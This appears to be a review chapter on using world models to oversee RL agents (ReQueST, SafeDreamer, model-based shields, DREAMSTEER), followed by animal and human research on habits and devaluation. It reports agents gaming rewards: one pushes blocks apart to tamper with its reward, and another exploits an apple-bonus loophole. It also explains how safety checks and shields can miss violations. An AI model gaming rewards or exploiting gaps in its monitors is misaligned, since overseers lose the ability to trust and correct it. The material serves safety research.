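Besides inspecting a world model for faults, an overseer can use it to catch or correct unsafe behaviour. People can judge accidents that occur only in the model's predictions, a planner can avoid actions with a high predicted safety cost, and a separate check can block an action before the agent takes it. Researchers have tested all of these methods, mostly in simulators, and several also work on agents that don't plan.

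### Asking people to judge imagined behaviour

An agent that learns by trial and error has to fall off a cliff to find out that falling is bad. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed a method called ReQueST that uses imagined falls instead:

1. Developers record behaviour in the environment and train a world model on the recordings.
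2. The method searches the world model for trajectories that would be informative to label. Some have very high or very low predicted reward, some make several reward models disagree, and some are unlike any earlier trajectory.
3. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model learns from the labels. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the person is satisfied.
4. A planner uses the world model and the reward model to act in the real environment.

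The trajectories with high predicted reward show the person what the agent would try to do if it started acting now. In a navigation task, the first demonstrations all moved up and to the right towards a goal, so the reward model gave high scores to places beyond the goal. Labelling those places as neutral corrected the mistake before the agent moved.

The navigation task also had a trap, far from where agents started in training but close to where they started in the test. ReQueST's agent never entered the trap, while agents that had learned from labels on real trajectories failed 75 per cent of the time, because their training had rarely taken them near it. When agents started from the same place as in training, however, ReQueST did no better than the other methods. The researchers also wrote the rules of movement into the world model by hand, and a program supplied the labels.

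In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people and a learned world model. The agent had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge of a simulated arena. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the world model. Contractors spent another ten hours judging clips generated by the model, drawing a curve for each clip to show how well the agent was doing from moment to moment.

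ReQueST's agent ate two of the three apples on average. A model-free agent ate all three, but fell more than 900 times during training even in the best case. ReQueST's training involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, all caused by contractors' mistakes. Removing those falls from the training data made no significant difference to the agent's safety in tests, so the world model did not need examples of falls.

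In a second version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks set the reward the agent received. The model-free agent pushed the blocks apart and barely collected any apples, the kind of reward tampering that Everitt and colleagues analysed. ReQueST's agent was the only one that could do the task, because its reward came from people who had marked contact with the blocks as bad. It still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

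ReQueST's agent also found a loophole, though. The researchers had added a bonus for eating an apple, triggered when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by repeatedly walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

The study also includes the kind of diagnosis that supporters of planners hope for. In one episode the agent turned away from an apple in plain view. The researchers found a rollout that led to the apple among those the agent had rejected, so the search had generated the right plan. The fault was in the reward model, which had not responded to the apple.

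Two practical problems remain. A 15-second episode took about 15 minutes to compute, even with 50 machines in parallel. The researchers also chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the arena itself, because none of their other tests predicted performance well enough. They acknowledge that this would not be possible for a real-world task.

### Adding a safety cost to the search

ReQueST treats danger as negative reward, so enough apples could in principle outweigh a fall. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) keeps danger and reward separate. It adds a predictor of safety cost, such as one point per collision, to Dreamer and sets a limit on the total cost. One version of SafeDreamer searches before every action, using the cross-entropy method with six rounds of 500 action sequences, each 15 steps long. In each round, the planner predicts each sequence's reward and cost,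 then scales the cost up to the length of a whole episode to compare it with the limit. If enough sequences are under the limit, the planner ranks those by reward. Otherwise it ranks all the sequences by cost, lowest first.

The usual limit was 2 points per episode. For an episode of 1,000 steps, that allows only 0.03 points in a 15-step plan, so one confidently predicted collision rules a plan out. Huang and colleagues could not set the limit to zero, because small errors in the cost predictor gave even safe states a slightly positive cost. With a limit of zero, the planner might have found no acceptable plan.

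Another version acts without searching. Its actor learns from imagined trajectories, as in the original Dreamer, but with a penalty for predicted cost. The paper's main figures come from this reactive version. On five tasks in which simulated robots had to reach targets or push objects while avoiding obstacles, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, with 94.3 per cent lower cost. The table shows three further tests.

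| Task | Agent | Task result | Safety cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing (cost for skidding) | Dreamer | 775 | 580 |
| | SafeDreamer, reactive | 763 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne (cost for hitting barriers) | Dreamer | 32.2 | 56.4 |
| | SafeDreamer, reactive | 25.3 | 0.43 |
| MetaDrive (cost for collisions or leaving the road) | PPO with a penalty in its reward | 72% arrived | 14.1 |
| | SafeDreamer, reactive | 100% arrived | 2.2 |

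Dreamer already had a world model, so the improvement in the first two tasks comes from telling the agent what counts as unsafe. In MetaDrive, a cost of 2.2 means the car still spent about two steps of each drive in a collision or off the road, and the researchers ran only ten test drives. The simulator reported every violation, so no human labelling was needed, but on a real road someone would have to supply that signal.

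The world model also has to represent the hazards, as it had to represent the blue tile in Chung and colleagues' experiment. When Huang and colleagues stopped training their world model to reproduce the camera images, the agent's safety violations no longer fell.

Limits of this kind apply to an average across episodes. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that they don't guarantee safety in any particular episode. An average of one collision per episode could mean one collision in every episode, or 100 collisions in one episode and none in the other 99.

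### Blocking actions with a shield

A shield checks what an agent is about to do and takes over if the result might break a rule. Traditional shields provide strict guarantees, but they need a correct description of every part of the environment that matters for safety. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a learned world model instead. The method needs only labels showing which states break a rule such as "no collisions, and stop at red lights".

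Before each action, the shield runs the agent's policy many times in the world model and counts how often it breaks the rule within a fixed number of steps. If the estimated risk is low enough, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a backup policy trained to avoid violations chooses the action. A critic estimates the danger beyond the last simulated step, because some mistakes become irreversible well before the violation occurs. For example, a robot that looks two steps ahead can avoid a vat of acid beside it, but may step onto a conveyor belt that leads to another vat.

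Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on a small set of Atari games with expert labels for unsafe states. It led to far fewer violations during training than other safety-aware methods, and in some games the agent also scored much higher. An earlier shield for Atari had used the game's own simulator to check possible action sequences. With 18 actions, there are almost 1.9 million five-step sequences, so simulating only what the policy is likely to do saves much computation.

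The paper also proves how many simulated runs are enough for a shield to estimate the risk to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. The number is 185 if the model is perfect and 738 if it is learned, which is still feasible. For a learned model, the theorem also requires the error at each step, measured by total variation distance, to be no more than 0.1 divided by the number of steps. For a 20-step check, the limit is 0.005 in every state. Meeting or verifying that limit would be much harder for an overseer than running 738 simulations.

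Other work on shields has the same limitation. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) states that its shield does not guarantee safety in the true environment, because safety there depends on how accurate the model is. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) simplifies prediction by limiting the model to what the safety rule concerns, such as a robot's position, but does not address the effects of model errors.

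Another weakness of Goodall and Belardinelli's shield is that it uses the same world model in which the policy was trained. If the model wrongly shows a gap in a wall, the policy may learn to drive through the gap, and the shield will not block it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Towards Safe World Models* that a model is more useful for evaluating an agent when it is independent of that agent. A shield trained separately, on different data, would be less likely to share the policy's mistakes.

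### Ranking another agent's proposals

The experiments with ReQueST, SafeDreamer and Goodall and Belardinelli's shield all took place in simulation. In *DREAMSTEER*, Cui, Arnaud and colleagues (2026) attached a world model to a real robot arm without retraining any part of the system for the new setting. The arm's existing policy, π0, turns camera images and written instructions into movements.

DREAMSTEER takes five candidate movements from π0, each ten steps long, and adds eight simple ones, such as moving left or closing the gripper. The world model predicts the result of each candidate and converts it into images. A third model scores how much progress those images show towards completing the instruction, and the robot carries out the candidate with the highest score.

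The researchers tested the robot on four objects unlike those in π0's training data, with 20 attempts at picking up and placing each.

| How the robot chose its movements | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0 alone | 23.75% |
| Best-scored of five movements from π0 | 42.5% |
| Best-scored of the eight simple movements | 0% |
| Random choice from all 13 | 0% |
| Best-scored of all 13 | 66.25% |

The second row is the fairest measure of what the ranking adds, because the robot chooses only among movements that π0 itself proposed. The zero for random choice is less informative, since most of the 13 candidates were simple movements that could not complete the task alone. In scenes with several objects, ranking also raised the share of attempts in which the robot went for the right object from 38.75 to 56.25 per cent.

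These figures measure task success, and nobody counted collisions or other violations. An overseer could use the same method for safety by replacing the progress score with a score for predicted safety violations, but the ranking would have to be more reliable. Scores for imagined clips correlated at only 0.66 with scores for the corresponding real clips, and the scoring model sometimes ranked a worse movement above a better one because their outcomes looked alike from the single camera. Each ranking also took about 13 seconds, although running the candidates in parallel would shorten this.

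### Having a model and planning with it

π0 with DREAMSTEER is a planner by the definition used here, because it compares possible actions by their predicted results. An overseer can therefore add planning to a reactive policy without replacing the policy, and remove the planning if it doesn't help. This raises the question of how much of the safety gain in these experiments comes from having a world model, and how much from the agent planning with it.

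No study has compared every combination, but the results suggest that much of the gain doesn't depend on the agent planning. The SafeDreamer agent that reduced cost by 94.3 per cent acts without searching. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield protects a reactive policy. In ReQueST, people correct the reward model before the agent acts, and Reddy and colleagues note that any reinforcement learning method could then train the agent. A reactive policy trained inside the learned model might have avoided the cliff just as well, but Rahtz and colleagues did not test one. Their model-free agent also lacked the 160 hours of human exploration, so its 900 falls can't be attributed to the absence of planning.

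Huang and colleagues compared searching versions of their agent with a reactive one and found mixed results. Among moving obstacles, one of the searching versions earned more reward than the reactive version, perhaps because it could predict changes as they happened. In a box-pushing task, the reactive version learned to wedge its head into a gap in the box and push quickly, a technique the searching versions had difficulty finding. Even a planner with a perfect simulator struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. The planner looked only 15 steps ahead and had no estimate of the danger after that.

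Planning is most clearly useful when nobody can retrain the policy, as with DREAMSTEER. Even there, the experiment doesn't separate the world model's contribution from the scoring model's. Cui and colleagues mention an earlier method that uses a value model to rank actions without predicting their results, but they did not test it.

### Violations that the model misses

A safety check that works well on ordinary behaviour may do much worse on plans that a search selects. Suppose a delivery robot's world model flags 95 per cent of unsafe plans in tests and never flags a safe one, and that one ordinary plan in ten is unsafe. If a reactive policy proposes one ordinary plan at each decision, and the robot stops whenever the model flags it, an unsafe plan gets through in 0.5 per cent of decisions.

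Suppose a planner compares 200 such plans and takes the fastest one that passes the check. Twenty of the plans are unsafe, and these are the fastest because they cut corners. The planner will carry out an unsafe plan if the model misses any of the 20. If the misses are independent, this happens in 64 per cent of decisions (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the planner compared only ten plans, one of them unsafe, the figure would be 5 per cent.

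The model's misses tend to occur together. If all 20 unsafe plans go through the same glass door, the model will probably miss all of them or none. The chance of missing at least one would then be closer to 5 per cent, but the robot would make the same mistake whenever it came to that door.

This is another case of model exploitation, so an overseer should measure how many violations the model catches among the plans the search selects, preferably by running those plans in a simulator the planner doesn't use.

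Overseers can also use a world model to detect trouble after it has begun. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, had a Dreamer agent compare its model's predictions with what happened next. An error more than three standard deviations from the recent average set off an alarm and started retraining. They tested this on a physical one-tenth-scale car after training the agent in a simulator. The alarm went off almost immediately, and the car's driving became stable after about eight minutes of retraining. The car crashed before then, since this kind of alarm can't prevent the first accident.

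The researchers then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun out of control in corners, and its reward fell by about 20 per cent, but the average prediction error hardly changed. The model had become much worse at predicting how fast the car was turning, but averaging this error with those for all the other measurements hid the change. An overseer relying on an alarm based on prediction error would need to monitor the error for each safety-relevant measurement separately.

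## Animal and human studies of habits

An overseer who edits a planner's objective expects its behaviour to change. Similarly, psychologists have long asked whether an animal that has worked for a reward many times will stop if the reward loses its value. They call an action goal-directed if it changes with the value of its outcome, and a habit if it doesn't. *Motivational control of habits* (Eder, Mitschke and colleagues, 2025) describes how neuroscientists have matched this distinction to the terms of reinforcement learning. On this view, goal-directed control is model-based, while habitual control is model-free and relies on stored values.

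If habits work like model-free policies, experiments on habits offer evidence about how reactive behaviour responds to correction. The evidence from rats and mice mostly supports the distinction between habits and planning. The evidence from people is much weaker, and some researchers doubt that habits involve stored values at all.

### Outcome devaluation

The standard test for a habit is outcome devaluation, which the two-lever agents faced in a simple form. It has three steps:

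1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the pellets less attractive. They either let the rat eat as many as it wants or inject it with lithium chloride after it has eaten some, which makes it ill. A comparison group keeps its appetite for the pellets.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

The experimenters withhold the pellets in the last step because a rat that tasted them again could learn during the test that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Both groups will eventually press less because neither gets any food, so the experimenters compare the two groups. According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), devaluation should directly reduce pressing only if the rat knows that the lever produces pellets and takes its current desire for them into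 account.

Christopher Adams showed in 1982 that the amount of training can affect whether rats press a lever less after its reward loses value. One group of rats earned 100 sugar pellets, at one per press, and another earned 500. After Adams paired the pellets with illness, the rats that had earned 100 pressed less than their comparison group, while those that had earned 500 pressed about as much as theirs.

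*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After some initial training, the lever delivered the drink only after unpredictable waits averaging 30 seconds. Some mice had two daily sessions on this schedule and others had seven. Before each test, the mice could drink one flavour freely for 45 minutes. Mice with two sessions pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other one. Mice with seven sessions pressed about equally in both cases.

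The overtrained mice also adapted less well when pressing began to reduce their rewards. Manusky and colleagues delivered the drink every 20 seconds but restarted the clock whenever a mouse pressed. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks.

Animals can work for something they have come to dislike. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, pairing saccharin with illness cut the amount rats drank from 26.9 to 4.3 millilitres. But in a test without rewards, these rats pressed the saccharin lever about as much as rats with no aversion to saccharin.

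But long training doesn't always produce a habit, so the number of repetitions alone is a poor guide to whether an action has become one. Rescorla and Colwill (1985), in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, reported the opposite result to Adams. The type of reward can matter too. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, which had only five rats in each group, rats working for sucrose became insensitive to devaluation and rats working for grain pellets did not, although both had pressed at similar rates in training. De Wit and colleagues also note that animals become less sensitive to devaluation when rewards depend on waiting than when they depend on the number of presses.

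### Damage to the striatum

The best evidence that habits and goal-directed actions depend on different processes comes from experiments that interfere with the brain. Most of this work concerns the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions.

The dorsolateral (outer) striatum seems to be necessary for habits. In *From habits to actions*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2002) trained rats on a schedule known to produce habits. Undamaged rats pressed a lever at similar rates whether or not the experimenters had made the outcome unpleasant. The same researchers' *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation* (2004) reports that rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum remained sensitive to the outcome.

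Experiments that interfered with the region only after training are more informative about correction. Manusky and colleagues used a drug to suppress activity in the dorsolateral striatum of overtrained mice, which restored their sensitivity to devaluation. In *Habitual responding for alcohol depends upon both AMPA and D2 receptor signaling*, rats that had worked for alcohol for eight weeks no longer responded to its devaluation, but they pressed less for devalued alcohol after an infusion blocked fast signalling into the same region. The animals evidently still knew what the lever produced, but the habit prevented them from acting on that knowledge.

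Damage to other brain areas has the opposite effect. *Coordination of actions and habits in the medial prefrontal cortex of rats* (2003) reported that rats with damage to the prelimbic area, near the front of the brain, were insensitive to the value of the goal even after limited training. In 2005, Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and others found a similar loss of sensitivity after damage to the rear of the dorsomedial striatum, which lies closer to the middle of the brain.

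These results suggest two separate systems, but recordings of brain activity are less clear-cut. In *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training*, rats were on average insensitive to devaluation both early in training and after extended training. Individual rats differed in sensitivity, but these differences did not correspond closely to activity in either region of the striatum, so it would have been hard to tell from that activity which rats were acting out of habit.

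### Failures to produce habits in people

Until 2018, only one experiment had shown that extra training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, for either one day or three, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The group trained for three days kept pressing for that snack.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect, twice by repeating Tricomi's procedure. When they compared groups, each group had at least 24 people, which gave them a good chance of detecting an effect about half the size of Tricomi's.

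| What people learned to do | Participants | Training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid an electric shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue |
| Press a key for M&Ms or corn chips | 64 | One day or three (about 1,900 or 8,600 presses) |
| Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | One day or three (16 or 96 blocks) |

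None of the five experiments showed that longer training made people more habitual. In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants. The rate of pedal presses for that wrist fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the wrist still connected, and extra training made no significant difference. The noise experiment came closest to an effect, but people with the most training were, if anything, more flexible than those with a moderate amount. In the coin experiment and the first snack experiment, the data were about four times more probable if training had no effect on sensitivity than if it had one.

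A few days in a laboratory may be too short to create a strong human habit. Telling people that an outcome has lost its value may also prompt them to think about what they are doing. But the other standard test also failed to reveal habits in people. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) describe this test in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. Responding prevents a reward, much as in the test that the overtrained mice did badly on.

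More realistic training has had some success at inducing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a phone game and found that sensitivity to devaluation fell with longer training. However, the people who engaged most with the game, and so had the most practice and rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed.

Differences between people may matter more than the amount of training. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) gave 199 people the same short training, in which swiping one way earned gold coins and swiping the other way earned silver. After one type of coin lost its value, many participants swiped only for the other type, but many others divided their swipes about equally between the two. In the first group of 108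 healthy people, the researchers classed 55 as goal-directed and 53 as habitual.

Some of the people classed as habitual may not have had a habit. Those who could say which swipe earned which coin were more likely to be goal-directed, but knowing which swipe went with which cue made no significant difference. Someone who doesn't know what an action produces can't adjust when that outcome loses its value. De Wit and colleagues raise a related doubt about psychiatric research, where people with compulsive disorders often do badly on devaluation tests. If extra training doesn't affect performance on these tests, doing badly may reflect weak goal-directed control instead of strong habits.

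Johri and colleagues also tried to predict who would respond habitually from brain scans taken during training. Using activity in the posterior putamen, the human counterpart of the dorsolateral striatum, they correctly classified 63 per cent of the first group. Their predictions ranked a randomly chosen habitual person above a randomly chosen goal-directed one 67 per cent of the time in new participants and 74 per cent of the time in psychiatric patients. These results are better than chance but too unreliable to forecast what any one person will do.

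*Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain and goal-directed behaviour* (Stein, Ruge and colleagues, 2025) looked for the opposite sign, a representation of the expected outcome. The researchers scanned 59 people who were waiting to see whether a slot machine would return a chip with a face or a house on it. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex showed which chip a person expected, and people with a clearer signal adapted better to devaluation. The researchers call this result preliminary.

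### Habits under time pressure

People may form habits in these experiments but suppress them before acting. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, tested this by giving people too little time to suppress a habit. Twenty-two people learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols and practised for 4,000 trials over four days. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols.

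With no time limit, participants learned the new arrangement in about 44 trials, compared with 40 when they had barely practised the old one, so an ordinary test would have found no sign of a habit. The researchers then played four evenly spaced tones and told participants to press exactly on the fourth. They controlled how long participants had to prepare by changing when the symbol appeared.

People guessed when they had less than about 300 milliseconds to respond. With 300 to 600 milliseconds, those who had practised for four days often pressed the old key. In the first 300 milliseconds after accurate responses became possible, they made this mistake 25 percentage points more often than after minimal practice. With more time, they mostly pressed the new key.

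Hardwick and colleagues explain this as a race between two responses. Suppose the habitual response is ready 350 milliseconds after the symbol appears, and the goal-directed response replaces it at 550 milliseconds. Someone who has to press at 450 milliseconds will press the old key, and someone who can wait until 700 milliseconds will press the new one. After four days of practice, this model fitted the data from 17 of the 22 participants better than a model without habits did.

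However, the experiment changed which key was correct, not what any outcome was worth. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* compared the two kinds of change. With 200 to 500 milliseconds to prepare, people made significantly more habitual responses when the keys had changed than when an outcome had lost its value. With more preparation time, habitual responses became less common in the task that changed the keys but more common in the task that changed an outcome's value. Time pressure therefore reveals practised links between symbols and keys, but it may not reveal insensitivity to value, which defines a habit in the animal experiments.

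In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose when a habit can conflict with a reward. Sixty people had 600 milliseconds to press the key that matched a target on a screen. In half of the blocks, the targets followed the same 12-step sequence, which participants repeated about 280 times over two days without being told about it. Occasionally two targets appeared, one with an 80 per cent chance of a reward and the other with a 20 per cent chance. One of the two was always the next step in the sequence, so the habit sometimes agreed with the better choice and sometimes conflicted with it.

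The researchers measured the habit by counting how often someone repeated a key press in the same context. If someone had pressed a key 80 of the 100 times they had just made the same two presses, that key's repetition value was 0.8. In their model, the probability of the better choice depends on the difference in learned reward and the difference in repetition value, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose the reward difference is 0.6 with a weight of 3, and the repetition difference is 0.8 with a weight of 2. The model then predicts the better choice 97 per cent of the time when it is also the habitual one, but only 55 per cent of the time when the two conflict. If the person can lower the habit's weight to 0.5 during a conflict, the figure rises to 80 per cent.

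Models in which the habit grew stronger with repetition explained participants' choices better than models in which its strength was constant. Participants relied on the habit when it agreed with their goal and inhibited it when it didn't, even with barely half a second to respond. So a fast, practised response can still depend on what the person wants.

### Are habits insensitive by design?

Eder and colleagues question whether insensitivity to value is built into habits. They suggest that people may see no reason to control a habitual tendency until the stakes are high enough. In a preregistered study, with hypotheses and methods fixed in advance, they scanned the brains of 41 people playing the role of stockbrokers.

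The participants learned which symbols went with which currencies and, separately, which buttons earned those currencies. Seeing a symbol then made them press the button for the same currency more often, although they had never practised the symbol and button together. Some researchers had treated this kind of tendency as habitual because it often persisted after people had eaten their fill of a reward. But when Eder and colleagues made one currency completely worthless, the tendency disappeared.

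Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, found the same pattern in a review of earlier work. Partial devaluation left such tendencies unaffected, while complete devaluation substantially disrupted them. In one experiment that Eder and colleagues describe, the experimenters made lemonade taste bad, but its symbol stopped prompting people to work for it only if they had to drink the lemonade immediately afterwards. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues more generally that a weak devaluation can cause researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

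The brain scans did not support the proposed explanation. Eder and colleagues had expected the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex to become more active as it stepped up control over the unwanted response, but its activity fell. They concluded that the brain was using the reward's current value, and they saw no sign of extra control. The result is also weak evidence about heavily practised actions, because the method deliberately avoids practising the response with the symbol.

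### Stored values or repetition

Researchers also disagree about what a habit consists of. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes the model-free account, in which rewards and punishments gradually build up a long-run value for each action in each context. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits contain no values, and that an action becomes habitual because the animal has often taken it in that situation, whether or not it led to a reward.

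The two accounts make different predictions about correction. Suppose the strength of a habit starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards 1 each time a rat presses a lever. After 20 presses it is 0.88. If the lever then stops producing rewards and the rat presses it five more times, the strength rises to 0.93, whereas a stored value would fall with each press, as in the earlier lever example. On Miller and colleagues' account, withholding the reward doesn't weaken the habit directly, and the habit weakens only when the rat does something else in that situation, perhaps because its goal-directed system intervenes.

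Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often people made a response independently of how much it earned. More frequent responses became stronger habits, and these habits had little relation to value-based measures. The phone-game study found that people who relied more on model-free learning tended to be goal-directed in the devaluation test, the opposite of what the model-free account predicts. Petrie, Parr and colleagues (2025), in *Maturation of striatal dopamine supports the development of habitual behavior through adolescence*, note that most studies have found no link between the usual laboratory measure of model-free control and devaluation results.

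There may be more than one kind of habit. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* reports one habit-like pattern that model-free learning explains best and another that looks like planning with whole sequences of actions. In the second pattern, for example, someone may deliberately choose to make coffee and then run through the steps without considering each one.

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) describe a possible mechanism for learning by repetition. They trained mice to go left or right for a reward depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. They also measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning, in two parts of the striatum. In one part, dopamine tracked the difference between the reward the mouse received and the one it expected. In the other, the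 tail of the striatum, dopamine tracked an "action prediction error", the difference between the action the mouse took and how strongly the situation had predicted that action.

This second signal shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, because the movement was no longer predictable. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change it. When the researchers triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as a mouse made its choice, the mouse became more likely to make that choice on later trials. Triggering it when the reward was due had no such effect.

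Repetition can't teach an animal what to do. In simulations, a learner with only action prediction errors kept repeating its initial random choices and never improved. A learner with both action prediction errors and reward signals improved faster than one with reward signals alone. The mice seemed to follow the same course, since silencing the tail of the striatum made little difference early in training but had a growing effect once they were choosing correctly more than 65 per cent of the time. The reward system apparently finds a good action, and the repetition system then preserves it. The link with devaluation is still theoretical because it comes from models in which such habits don't respond to changes in value.

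This dispute weakens the comparison with AI agents. IMPALA and PPO learn from reward, as animals do in the model-free account of habits. If animal habits instead persist because of repetition alone, their resistance to correction may come from a process that these algorithms don't have.

### Predicting and redirecting a habit

A habit is easy to predict for an observer who knows what triggers it. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press one of two levers for sugar pellets, depending on which signal they received. In a test without rewards, they mostly pressed the correct lever, whether or not the experimenters had paired the pellets with illness. An observer who knew the signal could have predicted the choice without knowing whether the rat still wanted the pellets. The rats with an aversion pressed less than the others only once pressing delivered pellets again.

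Habits are this predictable only in familiar situations. Greenstreet and colleagues' mice became less accurate when white noise replaced a sound they knew, and they had no habit for responding to the noise. To predict a goal-directed animal, we instead need to know what it expects each action to produce and how much it currently wants the result. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* points out that we usually explain and predict each other's behaviour as if it followed from plans, although much of it is habitual. Someone who mistakes a habit for a plan will expect the behaviour to change when the value of its result changes, but it may not.

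Linking a habit's trigger to a new response may work better than changing the value of the outcome. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes an experiment in which people trained for only one session. They made fewer mistakes after devaluation if they had planned what to do when they saw a particular symbol than if they had resolved not to work for a particular outcome. In another experiment, the same kind of if-then plan disrupted a response that people had practised in the laboratory for five days, but it didn't stop smokers from smoking.

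## Studies of how the brain chooses between planning and habit

Arbitration is the process that determines whether a person or animal acts from a plan or a habit. An observer needs to understand this process because a plan and a habit may favour different actions. Theories of arbitration usually treat a habit as a cached value, although some researchers think habits come from repetition alone.

### Control by the more certain system

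Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain relies on whichever system has the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. In their model, the planner and the cache each hold a range of plausible values for every action, and the action is assigned the mean of the range with the smaller variance. The animal then usually picks the action with the highest assigned value. Uncertainty here means not knowing the true odds, so a bet on a coin known to be fair has a certain value even though its result is unpredictable.

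The planner makes better use of limited experience, because a single observation can change the value of every action that leads to the same place. A cache passes this information back only one step at a time. But searching many steps ahead requires shortcuts, and the model assumes that each step adds error. The planner's value estimates are therefore more certain early in training, and the cache's may become more certain later.

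Suppose a well-trained rat presses a lever to release a food pellet and then goes to a tray to eat it. The planner's estimates have a variance of 0.002 from limited knowledge of the task, and each step of search adds 0.005. The cached values have a variance of 0.010. Evaluating a visit to the tray takes one step of search, so the planner's variance is 0.007, which is lower than the cache's, and the planner controls that action. Evaluating a lever press takes two steps, which raises the planner's variance to 0.012, so the cache controls the press. If the pellets lose their value, the rat will keep pressing the lever but stop going to the tray.

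The model's simulations produced this pattern. They also reproduced the finding that rats trained on two actions that earn two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation after long training. The cached values stay uncertain in this case because experience is spread over more actions. The evidence on tray visits is weaker, because the main experiment found a significant effect only when the researchers combined several groups of rats.

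The rule can hinder correction because a cached value becomes less certain only through new experience with the action. Making the food unpleasant somewhere else leaves the cached value outdated but no less certain, so the rule continues to give control to the system that uses it.

### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment usually tests each animal or person once. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that repeatedly tests whether people take account of changed values. On each trial, a person chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen otherwise, and B does the reverse. On that screen, the person chooses between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drift slowly between 25 and 75 per cent.

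Trials with a rare transition are the most informative. Suppose someone chooses A, unexpectedly gets the blue screen, and wins. A person relying on cached values becomes more likely to choose A again, because A ended in a win. A planner becomes more likely to choose B, because B leads to the blue screen more often. If the win raises the value of the blue screen by 0.1, the planner's value for B rises by 0.07 and for A by only 0.03.

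Seventeen people did 201 trials each, and as a group they showed both patterns. Daw and colleagues therefore described each person's choices with a weighted mixture:

Q = w·Q_plan + (1 − w)·Q_cached

The weight on planning, w, runs from 0 for pure habit to 1 for pure planning. Its median was 0.39, and the middle half of the group ranged from 0.29 to 0.59. The mixture fitted the group's choices better than either system alone, but for 12 of the 17 people, a standard statistical test could not rule out that they used only cached values.

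An example shows how much can depend on w. Suppose the pink screen is currently worth 0.5 and the blue screen 1. Planning gives A a value of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, and B a value of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.85. The cached values, learned from past wins and losses, are 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. The last column assumes the median randomness that Daw and colleagues found in people's first choices, and no general tendency to repeat the previous choice.

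| w | Value of A | Value of B | Preferred action | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | A | 74% |
| 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.64 | A | 56% |
| 0.50 | 0.675 | 0.675 | Neither | – |
| 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.71 | B | 55% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.85 | B | 74% |

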